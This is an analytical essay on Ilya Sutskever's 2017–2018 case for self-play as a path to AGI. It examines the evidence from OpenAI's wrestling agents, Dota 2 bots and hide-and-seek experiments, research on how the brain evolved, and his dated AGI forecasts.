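# Ilya Sutskever's 2017–2018 case for self-play as a path to AGI

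## What Sutskever claimed for self-play in 2017 and 2018

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-founded the research lab OpenAI in 2015 and was its research director in 2017 and 2018. He earned his doctorate at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, worked on the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition competition, and then spent three years at Google Brain. At OpenAI he argued, first in a private email and then in a series of public talks, that a training method called self-play might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly every mental task a capable person can.

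In self-play, an agent learns by competing with current or earlier copies of itself, or with other agents that train alongside it. The method was decades old by 2017 and had already produced strong backgammon and Go players. Sutskever argued that, in a rich enough environment, self-play could produce abilities that extend beyond games.

### Reinforcement learning and where the difficulty comes from

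Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. A neural network called the policy chooses each action based on the observation. In *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, a lecture at MIT in early 2018, Sutskever reduced the training procedure to a few steps: add some randomness to the actions, compare the result with what you expected, and if it is better, change the network so that it takes those actions more often.

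In one common family of algorithms, policy gradients, the rule has a compact form. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy picks action a in situation s, R the reward that followed, and b the reward the agent expected. Each update then moves the network's parameters in proportion to

(R − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

where the second factor is the direction that makes action a more likely. A reward above expectation raises the action's probability, a reward below it lowers the probability, and a reward that exactly matches expectation changes nothing. Sutskever described this kind of learning as robust and simple but not very efficient. It needs a great many attempts.

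It also needs tasks of the right difficulty. An agent learns nothing from a task so hard that it never earns a reward, or so easy that it always succeeds and R never departs from b. Researchers call the order and difficulty of the tasks a curriculum. Normally a person has to design it, but in self-play the opponent's skill sets it. If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, the reward for an agent that wins with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 in an even match and about 0.01 when the agent wins 99 games in 100. Copies of one policy win about half their games against each other, so the outcomes stay informative however good the policy becomes.

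Sutskever usually presented self-play together with meta-learning, which means training a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly. In meta-learning, each training example is a whole task. For instance, the network might receive ten labelled examples of something new and have to work out how to use them. He told the MIT audience that the main weakness is that new tasks must come from the same distribution as the training tasks, and in life they often don't. Somebody also has to supply all those tasks, and part of self-play's appeal for him was that the agents do this themselves by making the environment hard for each other.

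### From a private email to the lecture hall

Sutskever's case for self-play first appears in an email of 12 June 2017, which OpenAI (2024) published during its legal dispute with Elon Musk. He sent it to Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, and fellow co-founder Greg Brockman as the first of a series of "bi-weekly updates". The email covered computing power, the video game Dota 2, the rapid learning of new games, and robotics. Under the last main heading, "Self play as a key path to AGI", he explained in four bullet points why he found the method "magical". He could cite only modest work: simulated ant-shaped robots that wrestled, and agents that were supposed to develop their own language, which he called work in progress. On 12 July he wrote to both men again and gave dates for AGI.

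OpenAI's public statements began that August. On the 11th its bot beat a former world champion at one-against-one Dota 2, and OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) announced that the bot had learned the game from scratch by self-play. Five days later, OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) drew the general lesson that self-play can take a system from far below human level to superhuman, "given sufficient compute". Sutskever and four others wrote OpenAI's *Competitive Self Play*, the post of 11 October 2017 about simulated wrestlers and goalkeepers.

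On 7 December 2017, Sutskever had a twenty-minute slot, titled "Self-Play", at the *Metalearning Symposium* (2017) at NeurIPS, the field's main annual conference (then called NIPS). In *An observation on self-play* (2025), the blogger jonrxu recalled that Sutskever closed with a slide on the growth of the human brain and speculated about where self-play might lead in the long run. On 14 December, he spoke in Toronto in the Fields Institute's *2017-2018 Machine Learning Advances and Applications Seminar*, a series that the Vector Institute presented. His abstract for that talk, *Meta Learning and Self Play*, is his most concise written version of the argument. In it, he credits self-play with providing tasks whose difficulty rises in very fine steps, a pressure to improve that might never run out, and a way to turn computing power into training data.

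The MIT lecture followed on 1 February 2018, according to *Meta Learning and Self Play*, a set of notes on the talk. It was a guest lecture in a course on AGI, which may be why it has the longest discussion of that subject. The video went online on 25 April. On 24 March, Sutskever gave a shorter version at ScaledML, a one-day conference at Stanford. Matroid's *SCaledML media archive* (2018) lists this version as "Meta-Learning & Self Play", and the text of the talk comes from *Ilya Sutskever’s Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018* (Hart, 2018).

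### TD-Gammon and AlphaGo Zero

Sutskever began his discussion of self-play in both 2018 talks with its history. The oldest example he explained was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro of IBM built in 1992. At MIT he said that Tesauro had two neural networks play each other and trained them with Q-learning, and that they beat the world champion and found strategies the best human players had missed. He was struck by how modern the work looked. The networks had 10 to 80 hidden units, which is small by later standards, and the largest played best.

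The part about new strategies is right, and tournament players did change some of their standard opening moves after studying the program, but the rest is less precise. Tesauro used temporal-difference learning, the "TD" in TD-Gammon. After each move, the program shifted its estimate of the winning chances in the old position towards its estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game it shifted its estimate towards the actual result. Q-learning is closely related, but it estimates the value of actions, while Tesauro's program estimated the value of positions. Tesauro also did not report a win over the world champion. In his 1995 account, the strongest version to date played 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, and finished one point behind.

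Those two slips hardly affect the argument. A more important one is that Sutskever called the result "pure self-play". The versions that came close to the champions also used board features that Tesauro had designed by hand, and the strongest of them looked a short way ahead before choosing a move. A version that saw only the raw board played about as well as the best earlier backgammon programs. That is still remarkable for a network that started from random play, but it means human knowledge supplied some of the final strength.

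AlphaGo Zero, which Google's laboratory DeepMind described in October 2017, is the clearer example. It was given only the rules of Go, began with random moves, and after three days of training won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Sutskever said at ScaledML that it could beat all humans from pure self-play. This slightly overstates the evidence, since DeepMind tested it against earlier programs and not against people, but those programs had beaten the best human players, so the inference is safe. Lex Fridman, who ran the MIT course, was more exact in his opening lecture, *MIT AGI*, where he counted the previous AlphaGo among the opponents it had learned to beat.

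Sutskever left out the role of search. Before every move, AlphaGo Zero explored possible continuations, and its network then learned to predict the moves that the search had favoured. This requires an exact model of what each move will do, which the rules of Go provide but most real-life situations do not. The Dota bot was a better precedent for him in this respect, because OpenAI had trained it without tree search, in a game where each player sees only part of the map.

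### What he said self-play could do

Four claims recur from the June email to the ScaledML talk. One is that simple rules can produce complex behaviour. In the email Sutskever called this getting "something out of nothing", meaning that a competitive game may have short rules but an immensely complex best strategy. OpenAI's October post argued that designing a separate task for every skill takes effort and ingenuity, and that the resulting behaviour can be no more complex than the problems the designers think of, whereas competition has no such limit. At MIT Sutskever illustrated the point with film of an iguana escaping from snakes, as an example of an arms race in which each side's progress forces the other to improve. He also used Karl Sims's 1994 work, in which simulated creatures evolved both their bodies and their behaviour while fighting over a cube.

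How far a program can improve through self-play depends on the game. Two copies of a program that learn noughts and crosses soon reach perfect play, draw every time, and can improve no further. In the email, Sutskever wrote without qualification that the solution to self-play is to become more and more intelligent "without bound". By March 2018 he had added a condition, saying there is basically no bound "if you set it up just right". His claim depends heavily on that condition, but he did not say what the right set-up was.

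He argued most confidently that self-play supplies fair opponents. He wrote in the email that a group of children will find each other's company challenging, and so will a group of superintelligences. At ScaledML he said that you always win half the time, so there is a smooth path from agents that do very little to agents that may do a great deal. The claim about win rates is nearly true by definition, but it does not imply that the agents are getting better at anything in general. In rock-paper-scissors, two learners can cycle through the three moves forever, with even results and no progress. OpenAI's researchers met a milder form of this problem with their wrestlers, which learned to counter particular opponents and failed against new ones until the researchers varied the opposition.

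The idea that self-play turns computing power into data was the most practical of the four. OpenAI argued in August 2017 that a system that learns from human examples can only be as good as those examples, whereas in self-play the data improves as the agent does. Each game produces a new record of situations, actions and results. Sutskever told the MIT audience that this would matter more over time, because processors for neural networks were about to become much faster and researchers would have computing power to spare. Self-play also suited reinforcement learning, which needs a lot of experience, and it fitted his requests for more hardware at the time. In the June email he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly and said that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics processors within one or two months. However, the data covers only the world in which the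 agents play. More computing power yields more games of Dota, but that doesn't guarantee that a policy learns anything from them that is useful elsewhere. At MIT, Sutskever said the biggest open question in the research was how to use self-play to produce agents that can then solve the tasks people set them.

Sutskever's boldest claim was that a society of competing agents might become generally intelligent. He argued from human evolution, suggesting that our ancestors' brains grew quickly over the past two million years because at some point standing in the tribe came to matter more for survival than lions and tigers did, and a slightly larger brain helps against rivals who also have large brains. He presented this as his own theory and said that at least one paper in *Science* supported it. If the approach worked, agents living together in a simulation should develop language, negotiation,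 trade, politics and a justice system. TD-Gammon and AlphaGo Zero played only two-player games with fixed rules and a clear winner, where nobody gains anything by talking, so their results are not evidence either way.

He stated this last claim with very different degrees of confidence. In the June email, sent to a small circle that included one of OpenAI's main funders, he called self-play "a key path to AGI" without qualification. The October post expressed "increasing confidence that self-play will be a core part of powerful AI systems", which is a firm prediction but a smaller one, since a core part may be one of several and a powerful system need not be a general one. At MIT he introduced the argument as "a speculative digression" and based it on two assumptions, that a society of agents is a plausible place for fully general intelligence to emerge and that the Dota bot's rapid improvement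 would carry over to such a society. If both held, he said, the agents' competence should rise very quickly. He was therefore asking his listeners to suppose that general intelligence would emerge, and arguing only that progress would be fast if it did. In the same session he told a questioner that simply training bigger language models would go surprisingly far.

By his ScaledML talk, Sutskever had turned the claim into a question, asking whether self-play could lead "all the way from where we are right now to AGI." He called this more speculative than the rest of the talk. In reply, he repeated his points about the curriculum, the conversion of compute into data and the absence of a bound, but he did not answer yes.

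## How self-play trained wrestlers and game players, and what carried over

The wrestling humanoids in Sutskever's talks come from an experiment he helped run at OpenAI. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) tested whether agents competing in a very simple world can develop behaviour much more complex than that world. The paper also gives details that the talks left out, including how much the researchers had to arrange by hand.

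### Four games and a fading reward

The researchers built four one-on-one games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The players had either a four-legged "ant" body with 8 powered joints or a humanoid body with 17. In Run to Goal, each player tries to reach the far side first. In You Shall Not Pass, one player tries to cross and the other tries to block it. In Sumo, a player wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of a ring. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out.

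A win normally earned a reward of +1000 and a loss −1000. Both players received −1000 for a draw in Sumo, and a blocker that stopped its opponent but ended up on the ground got 0. A successful goalkeeper could earn 500 extra for touching the ball and another 500 for finishing on its feet. The researchers added these bonuses because they made the saves look more realistic.

A humanoid that moves at random falls over, so it would almost never score a goal by accident, and a reward for winning alone would teach it nothing. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with a second reward for basic movement and gradually withdrew it:

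r_t = α_t · s_t + (1 − α_t) · 1[t = T] · R

Here r_t is the reward at time step t, and s_t is the reward for basics such as standing and moving forward. R is the result of the match, and T is its last step. The term 1[t = T] equals 1 at the last step and 0 before it, so the result counts only at the end. The weight α_t falls linearly to 0 during training. When α_t is 0.5, a winner receives half of s_t at every step and 500 at the end. Once α_t reaches 0, about 10–15% of the way through a typical training run, only the result is rewarded.

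In each round of training, the researchers ran many matches in parallel until they had 409,600 samples of play. They then updated the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy, and started the next round with the new policy.

The humanoids learned to duck, tackle, block with raised arms and feint before a kick, though they were not directly rewarded for any of these. To check that competition was responsible, the researchers trained other agents that kept the movement reward throughout. Those agents lost clearly to the ones whose movement reward had faded. In Sumo they learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, and in the shoot-out the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. These results are good evidence for Sutskever's claim that simple rules can produce complex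 behaviour.

These experiments are weaker evidence that self-play supplies the whole curriculum, because self-play adjusted only the strength of the opponent and people adjusted the rest. Without the movement reward, the agents never got started. Kick and Defend needed another hand-made curriculum. When the ball and players started in widely varying positions, the kicker did not learn to kick, and when the positions never changed, it learned to kick only from there. The researchers solved this by gradually increasing the variation.

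### Choosing the opponent

The variance of a match result, p(1 − p), is largest between equals, and it also governs how much a small improvement shows in the results. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, used the Elo model from chess, in which an agent whose rating is d points higher than its opponent's wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−cd))

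where c is a positive constant. The slope of this curve is c · p(1 − p). A small gain in skill therefore raises the chance of winning about 25 times as much in an even match as in a match the agent already wins 99% of the time. Against a much weaker opponent, the results hardly reveal whether a change to the policy helped.

Bansal and colleagues found that training an agent against the latest version of its opponent worked badly, even though that version should be the closest match. In Run to Goal, where two ants trained side by side, one soon pulled ahead and the other never recovered. Sutskever told his MIT audience that competition is always level in a "well-balanced" self-play environment, but achieving that balance took some work.

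The researchers then compared several ways of choosing opponents in Sumo. They drew each opponent at random from versions δv to v, where v is the number of the latest version. A δ of 1 means only the latest version, 0.5 the later half of the training history, and 0 all of it. They trained one agent with each of four settings and matched the agents against each other at many points in training. The table gives the average results; the remaining matches were draws.

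| Opponents during training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (δ = 1) | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Last fifth of history (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Later half of history (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history (δ = 0) | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Bansal and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the agents' bodies. An untrained humanoid cannot stand, so a match against a very early version ends in a few steps and teaches little. An ant that moves at random in a small ring still gets in its opponent's way. This explanation fits the variance argument, but the poor results from training against the latest version do not. An evenly matched opponent helps, but an agent evidently also needs a variety of opponents.

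Balduzzi and colleagues explain why self-play works better in some games than in others. In a transitive game, one rating per agent determines who beats whom, so an agent that beats its latest predecessor also beats all the earlier ones, and self-play makes steady progress. In a cyclic game, wins against some opponents always come with losses against others. The researchers studied two-player games where both sides have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss, and proved that every such game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. How well self-play works depends on the mixture.

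One of their test games, Colonel Blotto, shows how a cycle arises. Each player secretly divides 10 coins among three areas. Whoever puts more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. A division of 5, 5 and 0 beats 4, 2 and 4, which beats 6, 1 and 3, which beats 5, 5 and 0. A learner that always finds a way to beat its latest version can therefore repeat this cycle without improving.

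Balduzzi and colleagues gave self-play and three other methods the same amount of computation. The other methods kept a population of past agents and trained new ones against mixtures of them. In both Blotto and a related game, the final agent from self-play did worst. This comparison slightly disadvantages self-play, because it sets one agent against whole populations. When the researchers counted every agent that self-play had produced along the way, it still came last in the related game but finished slightly ahead of two of its three rivals in Blotto, so some of the final agent's weakness came from losing strategies that earlier agents had learned.

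According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in games like chess and Go, where both players see everything and one wins what the other loses. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In games with hidden information, such as poker, or games where both sides can gain, self-play may cycle instead. Agents don't improve without bound in either case. Sutskever's imagined society of agents involves trade and negotiation, so it lacks the guarantee of convergence.

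After very long training, the wrestlers specialized in beating one particular opponent. Bansal and colleagues addressed this problem, too, by varying the opponents. They trained three policies together and drew each opponent from the current and past versions of all three. They then matched the best policy from this pool against the best of three that had trained separately. The humanoid from the pool won clearly more often, while the ants did about equally well, possibly because ants from different runs behaved similarly.

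This work produced no single rule for choosing opponents. Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, confirmed that a learner facing only the latest agent keeps cycling through strategies in rock-paper-scissors. In a small football game, however, agents learned most slowly against random past opponents, because so many of those matches were against weak players. Their method trained several agents at once and paired each with whichever it did worst against. It produced stronger ant wrestlers from the same number of matches per agent, but training four pairs of agents took about 4.5 times as long as an ordinary run.

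### Dota 2, from one player to five

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI began with the one-against-one version. On 1 March 2017 its bot learned to attack a simple scripted opponent while staying out of reach. In early May a tester who ranked above only about 15% of players said he was improving faster than the bot. It beat him in early June, and by the end of that month it was winning most games against a slightly better than average player. On 8 July it barely won its first game against a semi-professional.

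A month later the bot was beating professionals. On 9 August it won 10–0 against Arteezy, a top player, and on 10 August it won 6–0 against Sumail, the leading one-against-one specialist. Sumail then played the previous day's version and beat it 2–1. The next day, the bot beat the former champion Dendi in public.

OpenAI described the method as self-play with small amounts of "coaching". The bot received rewards for winning, for its health and for finishing off enemy units. The team separately trained the bot's opening, in which a hero slows down its own creeps before the opponent appears, and wrote a list of a few dozen sets of items it could buy. When a professional won a game on 7 August with an unusual early purchase, the team added that purchase to the list. OpenAI attributed the bot's rise to new features, better algorithms and more computing power, so the curve reflects the team's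 work as well as the bot's learning.

At the same event, OpenAI invited people to beat the bot by any means, and over more than 1,000 games they found three ways, although Sumail had called it unbeatable. Some players lured the creeps into chasing them around the map until the bot's tower fell. Others bought two items that made them faster than the bot at the start, and a few very skilled players killed it early with several quick spells in a row. OpenAI attributed these losses to situations very unlike the bot's training, which could still confuse it. The wrestlers had the same problem, because an agent that has practised against agents like itself may be superhuman against them but helpless against a strategy they never try.

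The bot did learn things about the game that a person could use. Sutskever told the MIT audience that a tester had beaten a better professional by copying one of the bot's tricks. In OpenAI's August post, perhaps describing the same match, the tester surprised Arteezy with a strategy from the bot, but Arteezy was ahead throughout.

For the five-player game, OpenAI first considered imitating people and collected 5.8 million expert games. Its eventual system, OpenAI Five, used none of them and trained by self-play for ten months (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). It lost both its games at the main Dota tournament in August 2018, then beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. The public then played 7,257 games against it and won 42. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games that OpenAI Five won, but excluding those, it still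 won about 99%.

This is the strongest support for Sutskever's claim that self-play turns computing power into data. Because the team had changed the game settings and the network more than twenty times during training, it also trained a new agent from scratch with the final design. After two months, using about a fifth of the computing power, the new agent won over 98% of its games against the original.

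OpenAI Five still depended partly on human knowledge. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, a script bought its items, and the team judged the extra rewards for things like collecting resources important for training. The choice of opponents mattered here too. The agent played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones to prevent what Berner and colleagues called "strategy collapse", where an agent forgets how to handle anything but its most recent self.

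### What carried over to other tasks

Berner and colleagues expected their method to work in any two-team game with a winner and a loser, provided computers can run hundreds of thousands of copies of the game at once. Their claim was about the training method, which would start from scratch in each game, whereas Sutskever's biggest open question was about the trained agent and the tasks people set it.

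Part of that question is how to tell an agent what to do, which Sutskever addressed later in the MIT lecture. He described work in which people repeatedly chose the better of two short clips of a simulated leg. An algorithm turned about 500 of these choices into a reward, and the leg learned to do a backflip. However, the leg had not been trained through self-play, so the example did not test whether skills learned in competition help with a new goal.

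His evidence on that point was Bansal and colleagues' wind test. They took a humanoid trained in Sumo, removed its opponent and pushed it with a simulated force it had never encountered. The force came every 50 steps and faded in between. They also pushed a humanoid that had learned to walk without an opponent. In the weakest wind, the wrestler stayed upright for an average of 372 steps and the walker for 179. In the strongest, the wrestler averaged 123 steps and the walker 95.

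The first push came after 50 steps, and the average agent trained to walk then lasted another 129 steps in the weakest wind and 45 in the strongest. These measurements do not support OpenAI's claim, in its October 2017 post on the wrestlers, that such agents "would fall over immediately". The wrestler was clearly steadier, and the gap in the weakest wind may be larger than measured because the test stopped at 500 steps.

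It is less clear what the result shows about self-play. The wrestler had been shoved during training, as Sutskever himself pointed out, while the walker had learned to move forward with nothing in its way. A better comparison would have been a humanoid trained alone to keep its balance against random pushes. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the wrestler became steadier from competing or simply from being pushed. Either way, the new task closely resembled the old one.

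Sutskever expected only some of what agents learned to carry over. When a listener asked whether agents would need a very accurate simulation of the physical world, he answered that they would learn general lessons in the simulation, such as how to solve problems, negotiate and persist. Outside the simulation, they would "have to start over to some extent", because many of their assumptions would be false. He compared this to going from school to a job, and said it was one reason training should never stop.

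OpenAI researchers tested the idea more directly in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Teams of one to three agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of the game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could move objects and lock them in place, but they received no reward for doing so.

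At first the hiders only ran away and the seekers only chased them. After about 25 million games the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes, and after another 75 million the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders responded by locking the ramps away at the edge of the play area. The researchers thought this would be the last strategy to emerge, but the seekers then found that they could climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter, because of a quirk in how the simulation handled movement. Finally the hiders learned to lock up every spare box before building.

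This looks very much like the arms race Sutskever had described, and the rules were as short as he wanted. But the agents needed hundreds of millions of games, and Baker and colleagues thought they were unlikely to go beyond these six stages in that environment. When the researchers removed the walls and fixed the starting positions, the agents reached only two stages.

To see what the hide-and-seek agents could do with their skills, the researchers gave them five new tasks in the same simulated world. The comparison groups were agents that started from scratch and agents that had explored that world alone, earning rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking several boxes in an unknown order, and placing boxes on marked spots. They did slightly worse than the lone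 explorers at counting hidden objects.

The fifth task was to build a shelter around an object. These agents had spent millions of games building shelters, yet they learned the task a little more slowly than agents that started from scratch, and ended up no better at it. Baker and colleagues suspected that the agents' skills were tied to the game in which they had learned them. On this view, the network could reuse its general representation of the scene, which helped with some tasks, but could not use shelter-building as a separate skill.

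The researchers also repeated the tests with policies saved at each of the six stages. Memory and navigation improved as the game advanced. On the lock-and-return task, the last-stage policy did 20% better than the first-stage one. Skill in handling objects showed no such trend. On the building tasks, a policy from the first stage, before the agents had learned to use any tools, did about as well as the later ones.

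## The step from competing agents to AGI, and its timetable

Sutskever expected general intelligence to develop inside the simulation, among agents that had to live with each other, so his route to AGI did not require agents to carry a skill like shelter-building out of a game. At MIT, he argued from two premises: that such a society could plausibly produce general intelligence, and that the Dota bot's rapid improvement would carry over to it "once all the details are right".

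The second premise by itself almost implies Sutskever's conclusion that the agents' competence will rise very rapidly. The first premise is needed to make that competence general intelligence, but it is weak, because a setting where general intelligence could plausibly emerge may not produce it. Someone who accepts both premises should expect the agents to improve quickly at something, which might be general intelligence.

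The argument also contains no dates. Sutskever told the same audience that a computer able to do anything better than a human "will happen", because the brain is physical. He said only that it would come "soon or, you know, whenever it's gonna happen".

### Rivals, food and the growth of the brain

Sutskever supported the first premise with his theory about standing in the tribe. He said a *Science* paper backed him but did not name it. His description of similar behaviour in social apes and social birds fits *The Mentality of Crows* (Emery and Clayton, 2004), which reviewed experiments on corvids, the family of crows, ravens and jays. Relative to body size, a crow's brain is about as large as a chimpanzee's.

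Some of Emery and Clayton's evidence supports Sutskever's case. Western scrub jays hide food and steal from each other's stores, which the researchers describe as an arms race. Jays that had been watched while hiding food later moved it to a new place, but only if they had stolen food themselves. Corvid and ape brains also have very different structures, as Sutskever pointed out. This suggests that similar problems can produce similar abilities in different kinds of brain, which must be true if an artificial network is to develop those abilities.

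But Emery and Clayton called these problems "socioecological" and included finding perishable food as well as understanding relationships in a large group. Clark's nutcrackers, which are territorial, hide up to 30,000 pine seeds and can find them six months later. The review also compared the abilities of living animals, so it is not direct evidence about why human ancestors' brains grew.

Studies comparing brain size across primates disagree about whether social life predicts it. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, controlled for body size and shared ancestry. They found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, but that several measures of social life did not predict brain size. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, objected that the usual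 statistical method assumes a species adapts to a new way of life immediately. Using a method that allows for slow adaptation, they found that more complex social life went with larger brains and a diet of leaves with smaller ones. Their best model combined diet, mating system and group size, and explained 31% of the variation that body size did not. Body size explains about 80% of all variation, so these factors explain only about 6% of the total.

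Correlations like these also don't show whether large groups favour larger brains or larger brains make it possible to live in large groups. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, therefore built a mathematical model of causes. Their simulated females divide energy between brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. A larger brain uses more energy but holds more skill, and skill brings in energy through four kinds of challenge, faced alone against nature, with a partner against nature, against another individual, or with a partner against another pair. The mix that best reproduced human brain and body sizes was about 60% alone against nature, 30% cooperation against nature, 10% competition between groups, and no competition between individuals.

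Competition between individuals is the closest of the four to Sutskever's theory. Under one assumption about the benefits of skill, it enlarged the brain but made the body smaller than a modern human's. When such contests were moderately frequent, the simulated females could stop investing in brains and bodies altogether, because large-brained rivals made energy so hard to get that reproducing early was a better strategy. Competition between groups could start an arms race in brain size when cooperation was also high, but brain size then cycled, as self-play can, or collapsed.

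The model does not fully test the tribe theory, because skill matters in it only for obtaining energy, whereas standing in a tribe may also bring mates, allies and protection. A later version has a similar limitation. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) reported that human-sized brains evolved in this version as a by-product of selection for fertility. That result follows partly from the model's assumptions. Survival is constant and fertility depends only on the number of mature egg follicles, so a larger brain cannot improve fitness directly.

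The newest reply from the social side is Dunbar's *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026). He reanalysed 31 pairs of primate species and found that larger brains went with living in large groups as a defence against predators, while a diet richer in fruit made it possible to sustain the extra brain tissue. He argues that human ancestors followed a similar path. His account gives both diet and society a role, but it doesn't fit Sutskever's version very well. Predators are the reason for the large groups, so they never stopped mattering, and the mental effort goes more into holding the group together than into outdoing its members.

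Large brains can also evolve in animals with little social life. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) compared 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish, most of which live largely alone. Larger brains were associated with shallow water and life on the sea floor, but not with any measure of sociality. The paper also cites a meta-analysis that found a positive link between sociality and cognition, mostly in mammals and birds.

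The modest form of the first premise, that social life helped intelligence to evolve, is still plausible. There is much less reason to think rivalry is enough, and a simulation in which other agents were the only difficulty would leave out most of González-Forero and Gardner's best mix. Sutskever did not rely on rivalry alone. When a listener at MIT asked about cooperative games, he answered that cooperation would be the winning strategy in a sufficiently open-ended game. He told another listener that people differ from other animals in how widely they copy each other. González-Forero and Gardner likewise suggest that culture may have kept extra skill worth acquiring. A society of agents could also develop a culture, but its members would then improve by teaching and copying, and Sutskever's best argument for self-play, that it provides an evenly matched opponent, would matter less.

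Sutskever returned to brain growth at NeurIPS in 2024. He showed a chart of brain mass against body mass, on which hominids, the human branch of the family, follow a steeper line than other mammals. According to the partial transcript in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, he drew a more modest conclusion than in 2017, that there is a precedent for biology "figuring out some kind of different scaling". In *An observation on self-play*, jonrxu took the chart as a hint that Sutskever might be working on self-play again, but admitted this was a romantic guess.

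The steeper line alone does not show what caused it. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, reproduced the hominin relationship between brain and body size in a model where selection never directly favours a larger brain. The model needed a challenging environment and, apparently, a culture that accumulates knowledge.

### What the Dota curve measured

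Sutskever said at MIT that the Dota bot had gone from random play to world champion in "maybe five months", which matches OpenAI's dates. The second premise depends on why the bot improved so fast. Sutskever said it was because self-play turns computing power into data.

The chart that OpenAI published in August 2017 plots the rating of the best bot at each date, so neighbouring points may belong to bots with different inputs and algorithms. The line is nearly straight. On this kind of rating scale, a fixed gain multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed factor, and OpenAI concluded that "the team improved the bot exponentially over time".

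OpenAI gave no breakdown for the whole five months, but it did describe the last week. Between the matches against Arteezy and Sumail, the bot's rating rose by three points, one from a better model of the opening and two from further training. On the day of the Arteezy match, the newest bot kept losing health in the first wave of the game, apparently to bait other bots into attacking. The team used Monday's bot for the first wave and the new one for the rest of the game, and finished the repair twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived. The bot later learned to counter the baiting through more self-play.

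Hardware was also part of the rise. In his June email, Sutskever wrote that every Dota experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores and that OpenAI would need more computing power just to win the one-on-one game.

OpenAI Five provides clearer evidence that self-play can be fast once the engineers have finished the design. The team retrained it from scratch with the finished design in two months instead of ten. That fits Sutskever's condition about getting the details right, but the premise leaves out the time engineers need to do so, which is the slow part. The Dota engineers could tell they were getting the details right because the bot beat better and better players. Nobody has a comparable test for a simulated society that is supposed to invent language, trade and justice.

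### The forecast of July 2017

Sutskever did give dates in private, and the emails that OpenAI published also show how his reasoning changed. In February 2016 he told Musk that AI lacked key ideas, that top people produce such ideas, and that massive clusters of computers "play a less important role". By 12 July 2017 he expected the hardware to lead to those ideas.

Sutskever listed several problems that were still unsolved: how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another, how to make it curious, how to train it to discover underlying causes as a scientist does, and how it could adapt to unfamiliar situations. But he argued that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, since researchers lose track of experiments that take longer. He reasoned that faster computers would allow larger experiments in the same time, and that "history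 indicates that the right algorithms will be found". He saw good reason to believe that deep learning hardware would become ten times faster each year for the next four to five years, a total gain of 10,000 to 100,000 times.

In July 2017, Sutskever expected that within three years robotics would be completely solved, AI would prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and there would be convincing chatbots, though none that passed the Turing test. In "as little as four years", an overnight experiment would use enough computing power for a real chance of "waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take "2–4 further years" of experiments in "a competitive multiagent simulation". Adding these estimates gives a date for AGI between mid-2023 and mid-2025. He thought the hardware could cost less than $10 billion.

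"As little as four years" is the earliest estimate for when the computing power would be available, and any delay there would also delay the later steps. The forecast for the last step is firmer, because Sutskever wrote that figuring out the algorithm "will actually happen" within the further 2–4 years. He also had a reason to be bold, since in the same email he asked to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 graphics processors to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million for the equipment, and warned that spending would have to grow exponentially every year.

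### How the dated predictions turned out

Sutskever underestimated how long work in his own laboratory would take. On 12 June 2017 he wrote that OpenAI would solve one-against-one Dota in a month, and it took two. In the same email he promised that within six months a robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of Chinese balls. The hand was supposed to learn through hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful example of reaching another. OpenAI presented a hand that solved the cube in October 2019, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 22 months late and using a different algorithm. It succeeded only 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles.

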